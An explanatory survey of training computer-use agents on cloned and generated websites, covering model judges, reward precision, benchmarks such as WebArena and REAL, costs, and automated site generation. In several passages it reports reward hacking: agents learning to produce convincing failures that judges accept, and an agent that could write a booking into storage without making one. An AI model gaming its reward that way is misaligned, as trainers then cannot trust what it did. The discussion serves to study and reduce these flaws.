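# Training computer-use agents on cloned and synthetic websites with programmatic success checks

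## Why training moves from live websites to replicas

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its ordinary interface, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, to pursue a goal given in plain language, such as booking a room or finding a recipe. Developers improve these agents by letting them practise, which requires a place to practise and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Agents can practise on a live site, which is a real public website whose database the trainer can neither read nor reset, or on a replica, which is a self-hosted site that imitates a real site or a kind of site. Replicas are one type of synthetic environment, a term that covers any generated application an agent can act in, whether or not it copies a particular site. Several research groups now prefer replicas for training, mainly because code can check a replica's database to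 see what the agent did.

### The agent and its reward

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the loop in which an agent works. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, the page's address and some information about the open tabs. It writes out its reasoning and picks one of 13 browser actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or switching tabs. The browser carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. The attempt ends when the agent chooses the "done" action, which gives the user a final answer, or when it runs out of steps or the browser fails. Researchers call each attempt, from the starting page to the end, an episode or a rollout.

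Reward is the number that the training program assigns to an episode, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. In rejection fine-tuning, the trainer samples many episodes, keeps those with reward 1 and trains the model to imitate every action in them, including wasted clicks.

Reinforcement learning makes use of the failures as well. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each episode with the rest of its group:

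advantage = (reward of the episode − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in an episode more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight episodes succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

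Under both methods, the model learns whatever behaviour is rewarded, so an episode that receives a 1 by mistake changes the model exactly as a real success would.

### Training on live sites with a model judge

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how live-site training works. The proposer, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude 3 Sonnet, receives little more than a website's name and writes tasks that a visitor might plausibly set. The agent, a smaller open model called LLaVa-1.6, attempts each task on the real site in at most ten steps, using screenshots with a number on every clickable element. Claude 3 Sonnet also serves as the evaluator, a role called a model judge. It reads the task, the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots, and returns a verdict of success or failure, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The agent then learns to imitate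 its own successful episodes, a method called rejection fine-tuning, and the process repeats over many rounds. For the live-site experiments, Zhou and colleagues generated 100,000 tasks and collected 4,096 episodes per round.

The design assumes that judging a task is easier than doing it. A model that cannot find a product and put it in a shopping cart may still recognise the product in a picture of the cart. The results support this fairly well. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on well-known public websites, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 14.9% to 22.3% with Claude 3 Sonnet as the training judge. With Qwen2VL-7B as the judge, an open model that could complete only 1.4% of the tasks itself, the agent still reached 21.7%. Claude 3 Sonnet also scored the WebVoyager results, so the training reward and the evaluation came from the same model. Human annotators checked 200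 episodes per method, disagreed with Claude on 8.6% of them on average, and confirmed the improvement.

Live-site training has since improved considerably. Yang and colleagues started a 4-billion-parameter model on 412 demonstrations, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on real websites, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the default judge. It reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, another benchmark of tasks on live sites. The case for replicas must therefore rest on the cost of live training and the tasks it leaves out, rather than on a claim that live training fails.

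### What a trainer cannot get from a live site

Comparing eight attempts at one task makes sense only if all eight start from the same state. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project that trains agents in synthetic environments, that a live site has no reset. Between the first attempt and the eighth, a hotel room may sell out, perhaps because the first attempt booked it. The rewards then differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, but training still reinforces or discourages those choices.

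The trouble grows over months as sites change and tasks expire. Zhou and colleagues had to drop every WebVoyager task on Google Flights and Booking, leaving 557 of 643. *Back to Basics* (2026) cuts the same benchmark to 536 by removing tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. One agent configuration scored 60.3% on the full list and 69.2% on the shortened one. The choice of tasks alone therefore made a difference of nearly nine points, more than the 7.4 points that PAE training added to the 7-billion-parameter agent. The judge also marked the agent successful on 17 of the 107 removed tasks. Some of those verdicts may be fair, since an outdated task can still have a defensible answer, but they are hard to confirm without the sites' own records. Impossible tasks waste the agent's attempts during training, or teach it to claim false success if the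 judge is lenient.

Many sites also try to block automated visitors. Pandya and colleagues tested one model on WebVoyager before training it themselves. It scored 66.5% through a browser service that gets around blocks on datacentre traffic, and 50.9% without the service. Trainers who cannot get past the blocks tend to avoid the sites that use them. *WebGym* (2026), a large collection of training tasks on real websites, excludes sites that frequently block the agent, and *Back to Basics* drops nine sites from Online-Mind2Web for the same reason. This keeps the data clean, but the agent then practises only on sites that tolerate bots.

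Reinforcement learning also needs many episodes, and running them on live sites seems difficult but possible, at least for small models. The run in *Echoverse* used 128 episodes of up to 50 turns for each update of the model, so 50 updates would take 6,400 episodes on 353 distinct tasks. Pandya and colleagues argue that live sites throttle automated traffic well below the rate such training needs. This is too strong as a general claim, because Yang and colleagues completed live runs that each took some 43,200 calls to the judge. They removed tasks on obscure or unstable websites and used browser software that retries failed page loads and separates a site's faults from the agent's. The judge calls cost a modest $545 or so per run, which they later saved by training a small judge of their own.

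Better judges and browser services don't make it safe to train agents on real accounts. An agent makes thousands of mistakes in training, and on a live service a wrong click can send a message to a stranger or move somebody's money. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, add that exploring agents may interfere with other users or break a platform's rules. Trainers respond by keeping agents out of accounts. The instructions to the PAE proposer, for example, required every task to be possible without signing in. The remaining tasks mostly involve finding a page and reporting something on it. Avoiding logins rules out email, banking, health records and most bookings, which are a large part of what people would want such an agent for.

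Finally, researchers can't access the ground truth on a live site. Whether a purchase went through is recorded in the environment state, the data stored behind the pages, such as database rows, sessions and files. The screen shows only part of it. Zhou and colleagues considered scoring episodes with code and judged this impractical without access to the hidden state. A model judge has to infer the outcome from screenshots and the agent's own account. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) give an example from a test shop, where a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported that it had "identified and purchased" the cereal. The shop's list of orders would have shown that the agent hadn't bought it.

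### False successes and reward precision

The cereal episode is a false success, because the agent earned the reward without doing the task. In a false failure, the agent does the task but gets no reward. Either error can occur with any scorer, whether it is a model judge or a programmatic check, which is code that compares the final state or the agent's answer with a stored condition.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) argue that false successes are more harmful than false failures because they reinforce wrong behaviour, whereas false failures mainly make rewards rarer and learning slower. Under the group comparison described above, a false failure does somewhat more harm than slowing learning, since a correct episode with reward 0 falls below the group's mean and training makes its actions less likely. In rejection fine-tuning,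 a false failure only removes a good example from the data, while a false success adds a bad one.

For this reason Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision. Reward precision is the share of rewarded episodes that are real successes, and it depends on three quantities:

- p, the true success rate of the agent on the tasks in question
- t, the share of real successes that the scorer accepts
- f, the share of failures that the scorer accepts

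Out of all episodes, a fraction pt are successes that earn the reward and a fraction (1 − p)f are failures that earn it. So:

reward precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Take an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and a scorer that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. In 1,000 episodes there are 100 real successes, of which the scorer accepts 90. There are 900 failures, and it accepts 90 of those too. The agent collects 180 rewards and half of them are for work it did not do. With the same scorer and a better agent, the picture improves quickly:

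| True success rate (p) | Real successes rewarded, per 1,000 episodes | Failures rewarded, per 1,000 episodes | Reward precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% |

The scorer gives the correct verdict on 90% of episodes in every row, and only the share of failed episodes changes. A scorer that does well on a mixed test set can therefore provide a poor training signal for a weak agent or for hard tasks, where there is most to learn. The share of wrong rewards in the PAE study can also differ from its 8.6% disagreement rate. It would be much higher if most of the disagreements were false successes, because an agent at that level earns few rewards.

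The formula also shows that rejecting failures can matter more for precision than accepting every success. When p is 10%, a scorer that accepts every real success and 10% of failures has a precision of 53%. A stricter scorer that accepts half of the real successes and 1% of failures has a precision of 85%. The stricter scorer needs more episodes to gather the same number of good examples, but this is worthwhile when episodes are easy to collect.

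Measured values of f for web judges are often well above 10%. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared judges with human labels on 106 episodes from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's standard judge accepted 60% of the failed episodes, and WebJudge, the judge built for Online-Mind2Web, accepted 40%. With a newer underlying model, those figures fell to 28% and 26%. The paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the real successes. It accepted only 1% of failures on a second set of 140 episodes, but it had been developed on that set, so 8% is the safer guide. For an agent that succeeds one time in ten, the 8% and 31% error rates give a reward precision of about 49%. The sample is small enough that a handful of episodes would shift this result, but it is close to the worked example above,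 even with a carefully built judge.

Newer judge models still lean towards acceptance. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled episodes from the web, phones and desktop computers, and found that the judges accept failed runs far more often than they reject successful ones.

Some direct evidence suggests that the scorer's accuracy affects the trained agent. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares reinforcement learning runs on phone tasks in which different scorers supplied the reward. Rule-based checks produced the best agent, and more accurate judges produced better agents than less accurate ones. Of two equally accurate judges, the one with higher precision produced the better agent, as measured by each run's best checkpoint. These results are suggestive rather than conclusive because the experiment used phone apps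 instead of websites and had three runs per scorer.

Sumyk and Kosovan correct for a judge's known error rates by subtracting its false-positive rate f from each reward and dividing by (t − f), where t is its true-positive rate. This makes the reward right on average, and on three desktop benchmarks it added 5.1 percentage points over uncorrected rewards. But the correction cannot identify which 90 of the 180 rewards are wrong, and rejection fine-tuning requires that information. In the group comparison, it has no effect if the error rates are the same for every episode, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. The correction also assumes that f stays constant, but an agent that earns rewards for convincing failures will learn to produce more of them, which raises f during training.

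A replica lets the trainer reduce f directly by checking the database for the order instead of inferring it from a screenshot. The trainer can also restore the database before every episode, run many copies in parallel and discard any that the agent breaks. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much realism the replica loses and how far the success check can be trusted. Pandya and colleagues accept some loss of realism in exchange for control, but an agent that improves on a replica may not improve on the live web. The check can also be consistently wrong, even if its code always returns the same verdict for the same result.

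## Replicas built by hand: WebArena, REAL and commercial clones

Programmers built replicas by hand before coding agents could generate whole websites, and AI companies still pay for hand-built ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an early and influential set of self-hosted replicas for *WebArena*. They meant the sites for testing agents, but other groups soon trained agents on them too.

### How WebArena runs

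To decide what to copy, the researchers sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories and kept the four most prominent: online shopping, discussion forums, code hosting and the back office of an online shop. They built the sites from open-source programs and filled most of them with data from real sites, then added a map, an encyclopedia, some user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad.

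| Kind of site | Software | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products with prices, images and reviews |
| Discussion forum | Postmill | 127,390 posts in 95 forums, sampled from Reddit |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories and more than 1,000 accounts |
| Shop back office | Magento's administration pages | Magento's own sample data |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The north-eastern United States |
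| Encyclopedia | Kiwix | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds the site's code, its database and everything else it needs to run. Starting the image creates a container, a running copy isolated from the rest of the machine. A saved browser cookie then logs the agent in to an account with existing activity. On the shopping site, for instance, the agent acts for a customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years. In the back office, it acts for a shop owner who can read and change everything.

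After the agent attempts a task, code written for that task checks its answer or the changes it made. To reset the site, the trainer deletes the container and starts a new one from the same image, which restores every row of the database. This takes a few seconds to a minute, depending on the site. At a minute each, resets for the 6,400 episodes of a training run like the one in *Echoverse* would take about 107 hours, but a trainer can spread them over many machines. Zhou, Xu and colleagues note that many tasks only read data and so need no reset. Skipping the reset is riskier in training than in testing, because an agent can mistakenly change data during a task that only required looking something up.

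With logged-in accounts, agents can attempt many of the tasks that trainers avoid on live sites. WebArena's tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and deleting a scammer's product reviews. The researchers produced the 812 tasks from 241 templates by filling in different names and values. Some are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, and the agent should answer that the task cannot be done.

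WebArena mostly copies kinds of sites rather than particular companies' sites. Its shop lists real products on Magento's pages, not Amazon's, and its forum shows Reddit posts through Postmill. GitLab is the exception, because the company publishes its software and the replica runs it. An agent can learn from WebArena how to filter a product list or find an old order, but it does not practice on the checkout of a shop its users are likely to visit.

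*SkillWeaver* (2025), a study of agents that build a library of skills, notes that self-hosting WebArena also gives researchers the source code and administrator access, which a trainer can use to look up what an agent did.

Training still puts more strain on the containers than testing does. Eight simultaneous attempts at a task need eight copies of the site, or one agent's changes will appear on another agent's screen. *WEBSERV* (2025), which proposes a system for managing such copies, criticises *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) for a set-up in which several agents can share one web server, which can lead to interference and unstable training. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) used WebArena, hosted on Amazon's cloud servers, as a baseline. It reports that there was no reliable open-source software for reinforcement learning on WebArena and that some episodes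 failed to execute properly. These replicas can be reset, unlike a live site, but resetting them thousands of times takes a fair amount of engineering.

### Real software and close imitations

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) uses a real product instead of a replica. Its tasks run on ServiceNow, a platform that large firms use for IT support, human resources and customer service. Agents work in "personal developer instances", copies of ServiceNow that the company hosts in its cloud and offers free to developers. The benchmark has 33 tasks, such as ordering a laptop from a catalogue or creating a user profile, and templates turn these into 19,912 task instances.

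For the 8,550 instances that involve filling in a form or ordering an item, the check queries the database for the record the agent created and compares its values with the request. The other checks examine the agent's answer, the filtered list, the page the agent reached or the user it logged in as. Each task also has a script that completes it automatically, which shows that the task is possible and helps the researchers find tasks that a ServiceNow update has broken. Such breakage is a drawback of using software that someone else maintains, and a frozen WebArena image avoids it because it receives no updates.

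In return, the agent has to deal with the awkwardness of a real product. Even after basic cleaning, the code of a ServiceNow page is 40,000 to 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). Forms hide fields behind tabs, and some fields become compulsory only when another field changes. A programmer writing an imitation would have little reason to reproduce all of that. However, *WorkArena++* (2024) calls the original tasks trivial for humans and adds 682 harder ones on the same platform.

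WorkArena came mostly from ServiceNow's research group, which had an interest in making its product available. When a site's owner offers no test copy, researchers can build an imitation. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) presented replicas of 11 well-known websites, including Omnizon (after Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb), GoMail (Gmail), UDriver (Uber), NetworkIn (LinkedIn) and FlyUnified (United Airlines). The builders wrote the sites from scratch with current web-development tools and tried to match the look and workflow of the originals.

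The replicas are deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same result. Prices, availability and messages never change, and the date on each site is fixed. The builders removed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots, and the agent starts logged in. A trainer can also use the site's address to switch on particular problems, such as a slow connection or a ride request that finds no driver. On the live site, these problems would occur only by chance, and a trainer could not repeat them for a group of attempts.

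REAL keeps the environment state in the browser's local storage, which holds a website's data on the visitor's own machine, instead of in a central database. Each browser session has its own copy of the site's data, so agents in separate sessions should not interfere with each other. Visiting a specific address on the site clears the changes.

REAL has 112 tasks, and scores them in three ways:

- For a task that changes something, code computes the state diff, which lists the differences between the stored data before and after the episode. The agent earns the reward only if every condition written for the task matches exactly.
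- For a task that asks a question, a language model compares the agent's answer with a rubric, a short written description of what a correct answer must contain.
- For a task with both parts, such as buying an item and then reporting the final cost, the agent has to pass both tests.

REAL's builders use a model to judge written answers, even though they chose every fact on the site. Judging is easier here than on a live site because the model only compares a sentence with a known answer. The state diff may also have a weakness, because REAL lets some agents run arbitrary code in the page. Such an agent could in principle write a booking into local storage without making one. A trainer can prevent this by limiting agents to clicks and typing.

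People with no prior information about the sites completed 96% of the tasks within three minutes each, so nearly all the tasks are feasible. The best model in the paper's main comparison completed 41% in 2025, but that score is now outdated.

### The United Airlines complaint

AGI, a start-up run by Garg, built an almost perfect replica of United's website, with the same menus and booking buttons and the airline's name and logo. According to a December 2025 New York Times report, which appeared in The Star as *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*, United's lawyers noticed the replica that summer and sent a takedown notice alleging copyright infringement. Garg renamed the site "Fly Unified" and removed the logo.

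The builders copy sites mainly because the real ones block their agents. Garg told the newspaper that training means running thousands of agents at the same time, and that "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked." John Qian, whose start-up Matrices also builds replicas, wants agents to try every possible way of completing a task. AI companies had started with recordings of people using real websites, and replicas let agents produce such data themselves. The builders and the newspaper's report both assume that an agent that learns to use a replica of United's site can use the real one, but copying the site's buttons does not prove this.

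That report did not settle whether the copying is lawful. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, said that using these sites for training could violate the copyrights of companies like United, but that courts may eventually permit it. Garg said he was not worried about further action now that the names and logos were gone. Qian said much the same, but acknowledged that the law was not completely settled. Removing a logo addresses the most visible part of the complaint, but does not settle how much of a site's layout and content a builder may reproduce.

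Garg and colleagues say they created the REAL sites for scientific advancement under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The argument seems stronger for a free research benchmark than for a replica sold to an AI company, since American courts consider whether a use is commercial. WebArena largely avoids the copyright problem with its software because it is open source, but it too contains data taken from real sites.

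Website owners can also make copying and automated use harder without suing over a replica. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Google has tightened the limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to reproduce. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a tool that shops on Amazon for its users. The case concerns an agent on the live site, not a replica, but training a shopping agent on a copy of Amazon is less useful if the agent is not allowed on the real site.

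### Why a replica does not supply its own reward

A database records what the agent did, but somebody has to define success for each task by writing down which order, message or setting should exist at the end. For WebArena, three of the researchers who knew JavaScript wrote the programs that check changes to a site. To prepare a check, they had to carry out the whole task and examine the states along the way. For tasks that asked a question, two people separately wrote down the answer, and a third settled any disagreement.

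Templates let one check cover many variations of a task. The code that checks "order this item in this quantity" can also handle other items and quantities, which is how WorkArena gets nearly 20,000 instances from 33 tasks. But the agent still practises only the kinds of task that somebody has thought of, and it needs new tasks once it has mastered the old ones.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *WebRL* when they trained agents inside WebArena. They had about 1,000 instructions with worked solutions and considered that far too few, so they had a language model write new instructions based on tasks the agent had failed. A failed request for a best-sellers report, for example, might lead to a request for the same report with different dates and clearer wording. They kept the new instructions that looked neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, and used GPT-4o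 to remove those that WebArena could not support.

The new tasks came without success checks, so Qi and colleagues trained a model to judge the results, which they call a reward model. It takes as input the instruction, the list of the agent's actions and the code of the final page. If it gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO", the episode earns a reward of 1. Although the researchers controlled the sites' databases, the reward came from a model's judgment of the final page, much as it would on a live site.

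The reward model still depended on the human-written checks, because they labelled its training examples. Qi and colleagues reworded existing tasks, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the checks to match. They then had agents attempt these tasks and used the checks' results as labels. The reward model could therefore learn the checks' errors, and *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* is one of several papers to report that WebArena's original code grades some tasks incorrectly.

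On WebArena test tasks, the reward model agreed with the checks 80.8% of the time, and on 100 episodes labelled by people it was right 79.4% of the time. Three judges based on GPT-4 scored between 70% and 73% on the same two sets. If the reward model is right about 80% of successes and 80% of failures, and the agent completes one task in five, then out of 1,000 episodes the model would reward 160 of the 200 successes and 160 of the 800 failures, for a reward precision of 50%. The real precision may be higher, because the model may wrongly reward fewer failures than this example assumes. Errors can also persist, because WebRL saves the episodes it counts as successes and trains on some of them again in later rounds.

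The agents still improved a good deal, so a learned reward of this quality can be useful. *Weblica* (2026), which builds reproducible training environments, similarly used GPT-4o as the judge, on the grounds that many web tasks are too open-ended for a program to check. The judge agreed with human evaluators on 88% of episodes. Writing a check for every task takes a lot of labour when the range of tasks is wide.

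### What replicas and their tasks cost

Kourabi and Patel report that a cloned website often costs about $20,000 on the commercial market. Some suppliers hire overseas developers to reproduce the interface of a site such as DoorDash. OpenAI has bought hundreds of sites to develop its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, a few hundred sites would cost several million dollars, but a laboratory pays for each site once and can reuse it for later models.

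Replicas of more complex products cost more. In early 2026 Barber and Denain published a survey of the industry with the research group Epoch AI, based on input from 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories. One of them put a high-quality replica of Slack, the workplace chat program, or a similar product at around $300,000. Several put a single task, including the code or rubric that grades it, at $200 to $2,000. Two founders said that a laboratory pays four to five times as much for exclusive access to the material.

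A single replica can support hundreds of tasks. At the quoted range, 300 tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000, which is three to thirty times the price of a $20,000 site. Cheap tasks can also end up costing more in training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, and much of that is wasted if the check rewards the wrong thing. Their interviewees consistently said the most important mark of quality was resistance to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the work.

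These figures are rough because most contracts are private and the numbers come from interviews and analysts. The market's growth is easier to see. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling training environments of various kinds at the start of 2026. The Information reported that Fleet, which sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, had grown from $1 million in annualized revenue late the previous year to more than $60 million. Its source was one person who knew about the company's funding talks. The figure is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four, which makes a company look larger if it is growing fast or has just signed a large contract.

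During 2026 the suppliers moved from cloning single websites towards simulating whole workplaces. Bespoke Labs, which sells simulated firms with code, support tickets, email and Slack threads, had raised $40 million by July, as Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. The same month Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications. Deeptune supplies the software, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and the checks, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. WebRL could not get both the software and the tasks and checks from WebArena alone.

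In October, Plato raised $16 million to pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, the company checks both the agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules. Plato says this stops agents from scoring well by gaming the test, though the company is describing its own product.

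Paying for replicas has not guaranteed their quality. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that there are sound reasons to use clones, but that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that suppliers let a coding model write it with little checking. An agent in a buggy clone can do everything right and still fail because a button does not work, and no success check can correct for that.

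## Generating websites with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run commands and try again when something fails. In 2026 several research groups used coding agents to build training sites. In two cases each site cost about $4, while a commercial clone often costs around $20,000. At $4 a site, a group can generate hundreds of them, but it can't have people click through them all looking for dead buttons, so the system that generates the sites also has to check whether they work.

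### VeriEnv: copying a site from screenshots

In March 2026, Chae and colleagues presented VeriEnv, their system for copying real websites automatically. A coding agent receives screenshots of a site and produces the application's code, a database of realistic but invented records, and a Python interface. The interface's functions let a program read the database or use the site's features without opening a browser. Only the success checks use this interface, so the agent in training has to click through the pages.

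The work goes in this order:

1. The coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 running in the programming tool Cursor, studies the screenshots and writes a description of the site.
2. It writes the pages, the server code, the database and the Python interface.
3. It writes one script that starts the site and another that restores the database to its first state.
4. It opens the running site through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser with code, tries the features, compares the pages with the screenshots and files a report on each bug.
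5. It fixes the bugs and tests the site again.
6. A language model writes 50 tasks for the site and runs code through the Python interface to confirm that each one has an answer.

The bug reports for a copy of the website of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, give examples of what goes wrong. The first version of the home page lacked several sections, and a long article on Covid tests had been reduced to a few paragraphs. Other faults would not have shown up in a screenshot. The browser did not save the customer's signed-in status, so the order history page kept prompting for a login. The reset script sometimes left an old copy of the site running, so the new one did not start properly. The coding agent found and fixed both of these faults.

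A screenshot shows how a page looks but little of how it behaves, so the coding agent has to guess what a filter does or what happens after a purchase. The agent also has to keep working until the site is finished. Chae and colleagues found that two other coding tools, Claude's command-line program and OpenHands, often stopped while the site was still broken or the Python interface was missing. Open models had trouble diagnosing faults in page layout.

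Generating a site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and task writing. Of 136 candidate sites, 39 (29%) failed. The most common causes were a missing start-up script and a failure to generate tasks. Other sites ran but had faulty network settings. Some tried to use a network port that another site already occupied, and some had security settings that stopped the page from calling its own server. The port conflicts came largely from running more than 100 sites on one machine, and separate containers would probably prevent them. Sites that depend on video or documents, such as YouTube and arXiv, are harder to copy faithfully, though the coding agent can add placeholder files.

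Chae and colleagues used the remaining 97 sites for training. Elsewhere they report 149 sites and 7,400 tasks without explaining the difference. The 149 sites can't be a subset of the 136 candidates. They may include 13 sites that the researchers later dropped for overlapping with the test benchmarks, since the training set excluded such sites, but this is a guess.

Four graduate students then checked 30 samples by hand. Links and forms always worked, logins worked 95% of the time, filters 88% and search 81%. The students judged 90% of the tasks possible, and the rest were still impossible or unclear after debugging.

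Some impossible tasks get through partly because VeriEnv confirms them through a Python interface instead of the web page. For example, one task asks for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. The code looks it up in the database, which proves that an answer exists. If the search box on the page is broken, the code still finds the apartment but the agent can't. Resets also caused errors on some sites, because the reset script refilled the database with different random data and the stored answers no longer matched what the agent saw.

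### AutoWebWorld: writing the rules first

*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theme and the name of a well-known site, such as GitHub, rather than from pictures of the site. Before a coding agent builds any pages, a language model describes how the site behaves as a finite state machine, which is a set of states and the moves between them.

- A state is the current page together with the values that matter on it, such as the search text, the chosen filters or the contents of the cart. The same page with a different cart is a different state.
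- An action is something the user can do. It has preconditions, which must hold before it works, and effects, which are the values it changes. It also has a list of the clicks and keystrokes that carry it out.
- A transition is the move from one state to the next. If the preconditions hold, the effects apply and the site may open another page. If they do not, nothing changes. The same action in the same state always gives the same result.

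Consider a lamp shop with three pages. The results page stores a search text and a selected item, both empty at the start. The product page stores the selected item and a colour. The confirmation page stores nothing, and reaching it completes the task. The shop has four actions:

| Action | Page | Precondition | Effect | Next page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "lamp" | Results | None | Search text = lamp | Results |
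| Open the lamp | Results | Search text = lamp | Item = lamp | Product |
| Choose white | Product | Item = lamp | Colour = white | Product |
| Buy | Product | Colour is not empty | None | Confirmation |

A program can now solve the task before the shop exists. It uses breadth-first search, which tries every permitted action from the starting state, then every permitted action from each new state it reaches. At first, the only permitted action is to search the shop. The program can then open the lamp's page, and the selected item carries over because both pages have a value of that name. Buying does nothing while the colour is empty, but after the program chooses white, buying leads to the confirmation page. The shortest solution therefore has four actions, and the program can record the exact state after each one.

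In the real system, one GPT-5.1 model proposes the rules, a second checks them and a third revises them. The checks require, among other things, that the user can reach every goal page from the starting page and that a new search returns the user to the first page of results. The models repeat the cycle until the rules pass.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes the site from the rules, a batch of pages at a time. If the project fails to build, the coding agent reads the error messages and repairs it. A site that builds may still have buttons that do nothing, so Wu and colleagues give every button and field a fixed name in the rules, which the coding agent must also use in the site. A script uses these names to replay each solution in a browser, and the researchers discard a solution if an element is missing or does not respond. Finally, another model writes a task instruction to fit a working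 solution.

The project produced 29 sites and 11,663 trajectories, which are recorded solutions with a screenshot for each action. The trajectories average 21.9 steps. The project cost $447.37 in total, or $0.04 per trajectory. Of that, $109.36 went to writing the rules and building the sites, about $4 per site, and $272.17 went to generating written reasoning for individual steps.

The figure of $0.04 per trajectory understates the cost of the data because many trajectories are near-copies of each other. Wu and colleagues kept one trajectory per task for training, which left 1,215. Dividing the same total cost by 1,215 gives $0.37 per trajectory, within the range of $0.15 to $1.00 that they give for earlier collections from live sites and human demonstrations. The full set of trajectories is also concentrated on a few sites, with 1,685 from the GitHub copy and 35 from the Microsoft Teams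 copy.

The sites are fairly simple. All their code runs in the visitor's browser and their data comes from a prepared file, so a message one user sends can't reach another user's inbox. *Weblica* accepts the same limit in order to produce more sites. It used Claude Code to write 2,560 training sites with 44,227 tasks. None of the sites has a server, and setting up or resetting one takes a fraction of a second.

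The replay also removes the solution that ran into a dead button but leaves the button on the page. This does little harm in Wu and colleagues' training because the agent learns from recorded steps, but an agent that explored the same sites freely could still press the button.

### Trustworthy worlds: repairing a site before training

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 500 freshly generated sites in August, including shops, banks and government services, each with 15 to 30 pages. They found that 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. The average site had 12.4 defects, 4.9 of which made a task impossible.

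The system takes a short description of a kind of site, and a language model turns it into a scaffold that lists the site's pages, links, database records, tasks and state-change markers. Each state-change marker belongs to a button that saves something. It specifies when the button works and which database fields the button may read or change. For example, the marker on "Add to cart" might require the product to be in stock and allow changes only to the cart.

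One of the generated shops came with the task of buying a wireless mouse for under $30. Its pages looked plausible, but it had four faults:

- The site had no working route to the cart page.
- The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page.
- "Add to cart" changed what the page displayed but not the stored cart.
- The success check looked for an order marked "placed", and no button on the site could mark one.

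No agent could have earned the reward. The repair added the cart page, used the database price everywhere, connected the button to the stored cart and created an order button that worked.

Ordinary code finds the simpler faults, such as links to missing pages and invalid values. Four copies of GPT-4, each with different instructions, act as verifiers. They check for faults in page structure, content that makes no sense, facts that differ between pages, and tasks that can't be finished. When one verifier finds a fault, another can check again. For example, if a page is missing, the task verifier rechecks the tasks that need it. The system also searches for a sequence of actions that completes each task within a set number of steps.

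Some faults have to wait for others, since a checkout button can't be tested until the checkout page exists. Among the faults that are ready for repair, the system starts with the highest score:

priority = λ₁ × severity + λ₂ × log(1 + number of faults that depend on this one) + λ₃ × number of pages and tasks affected − λ₄ × cost of repair

The λs are fixed weights. Each repair changes only the parts of the site named in the fault report, and the system then rechecks the surrounding pages and tasks.

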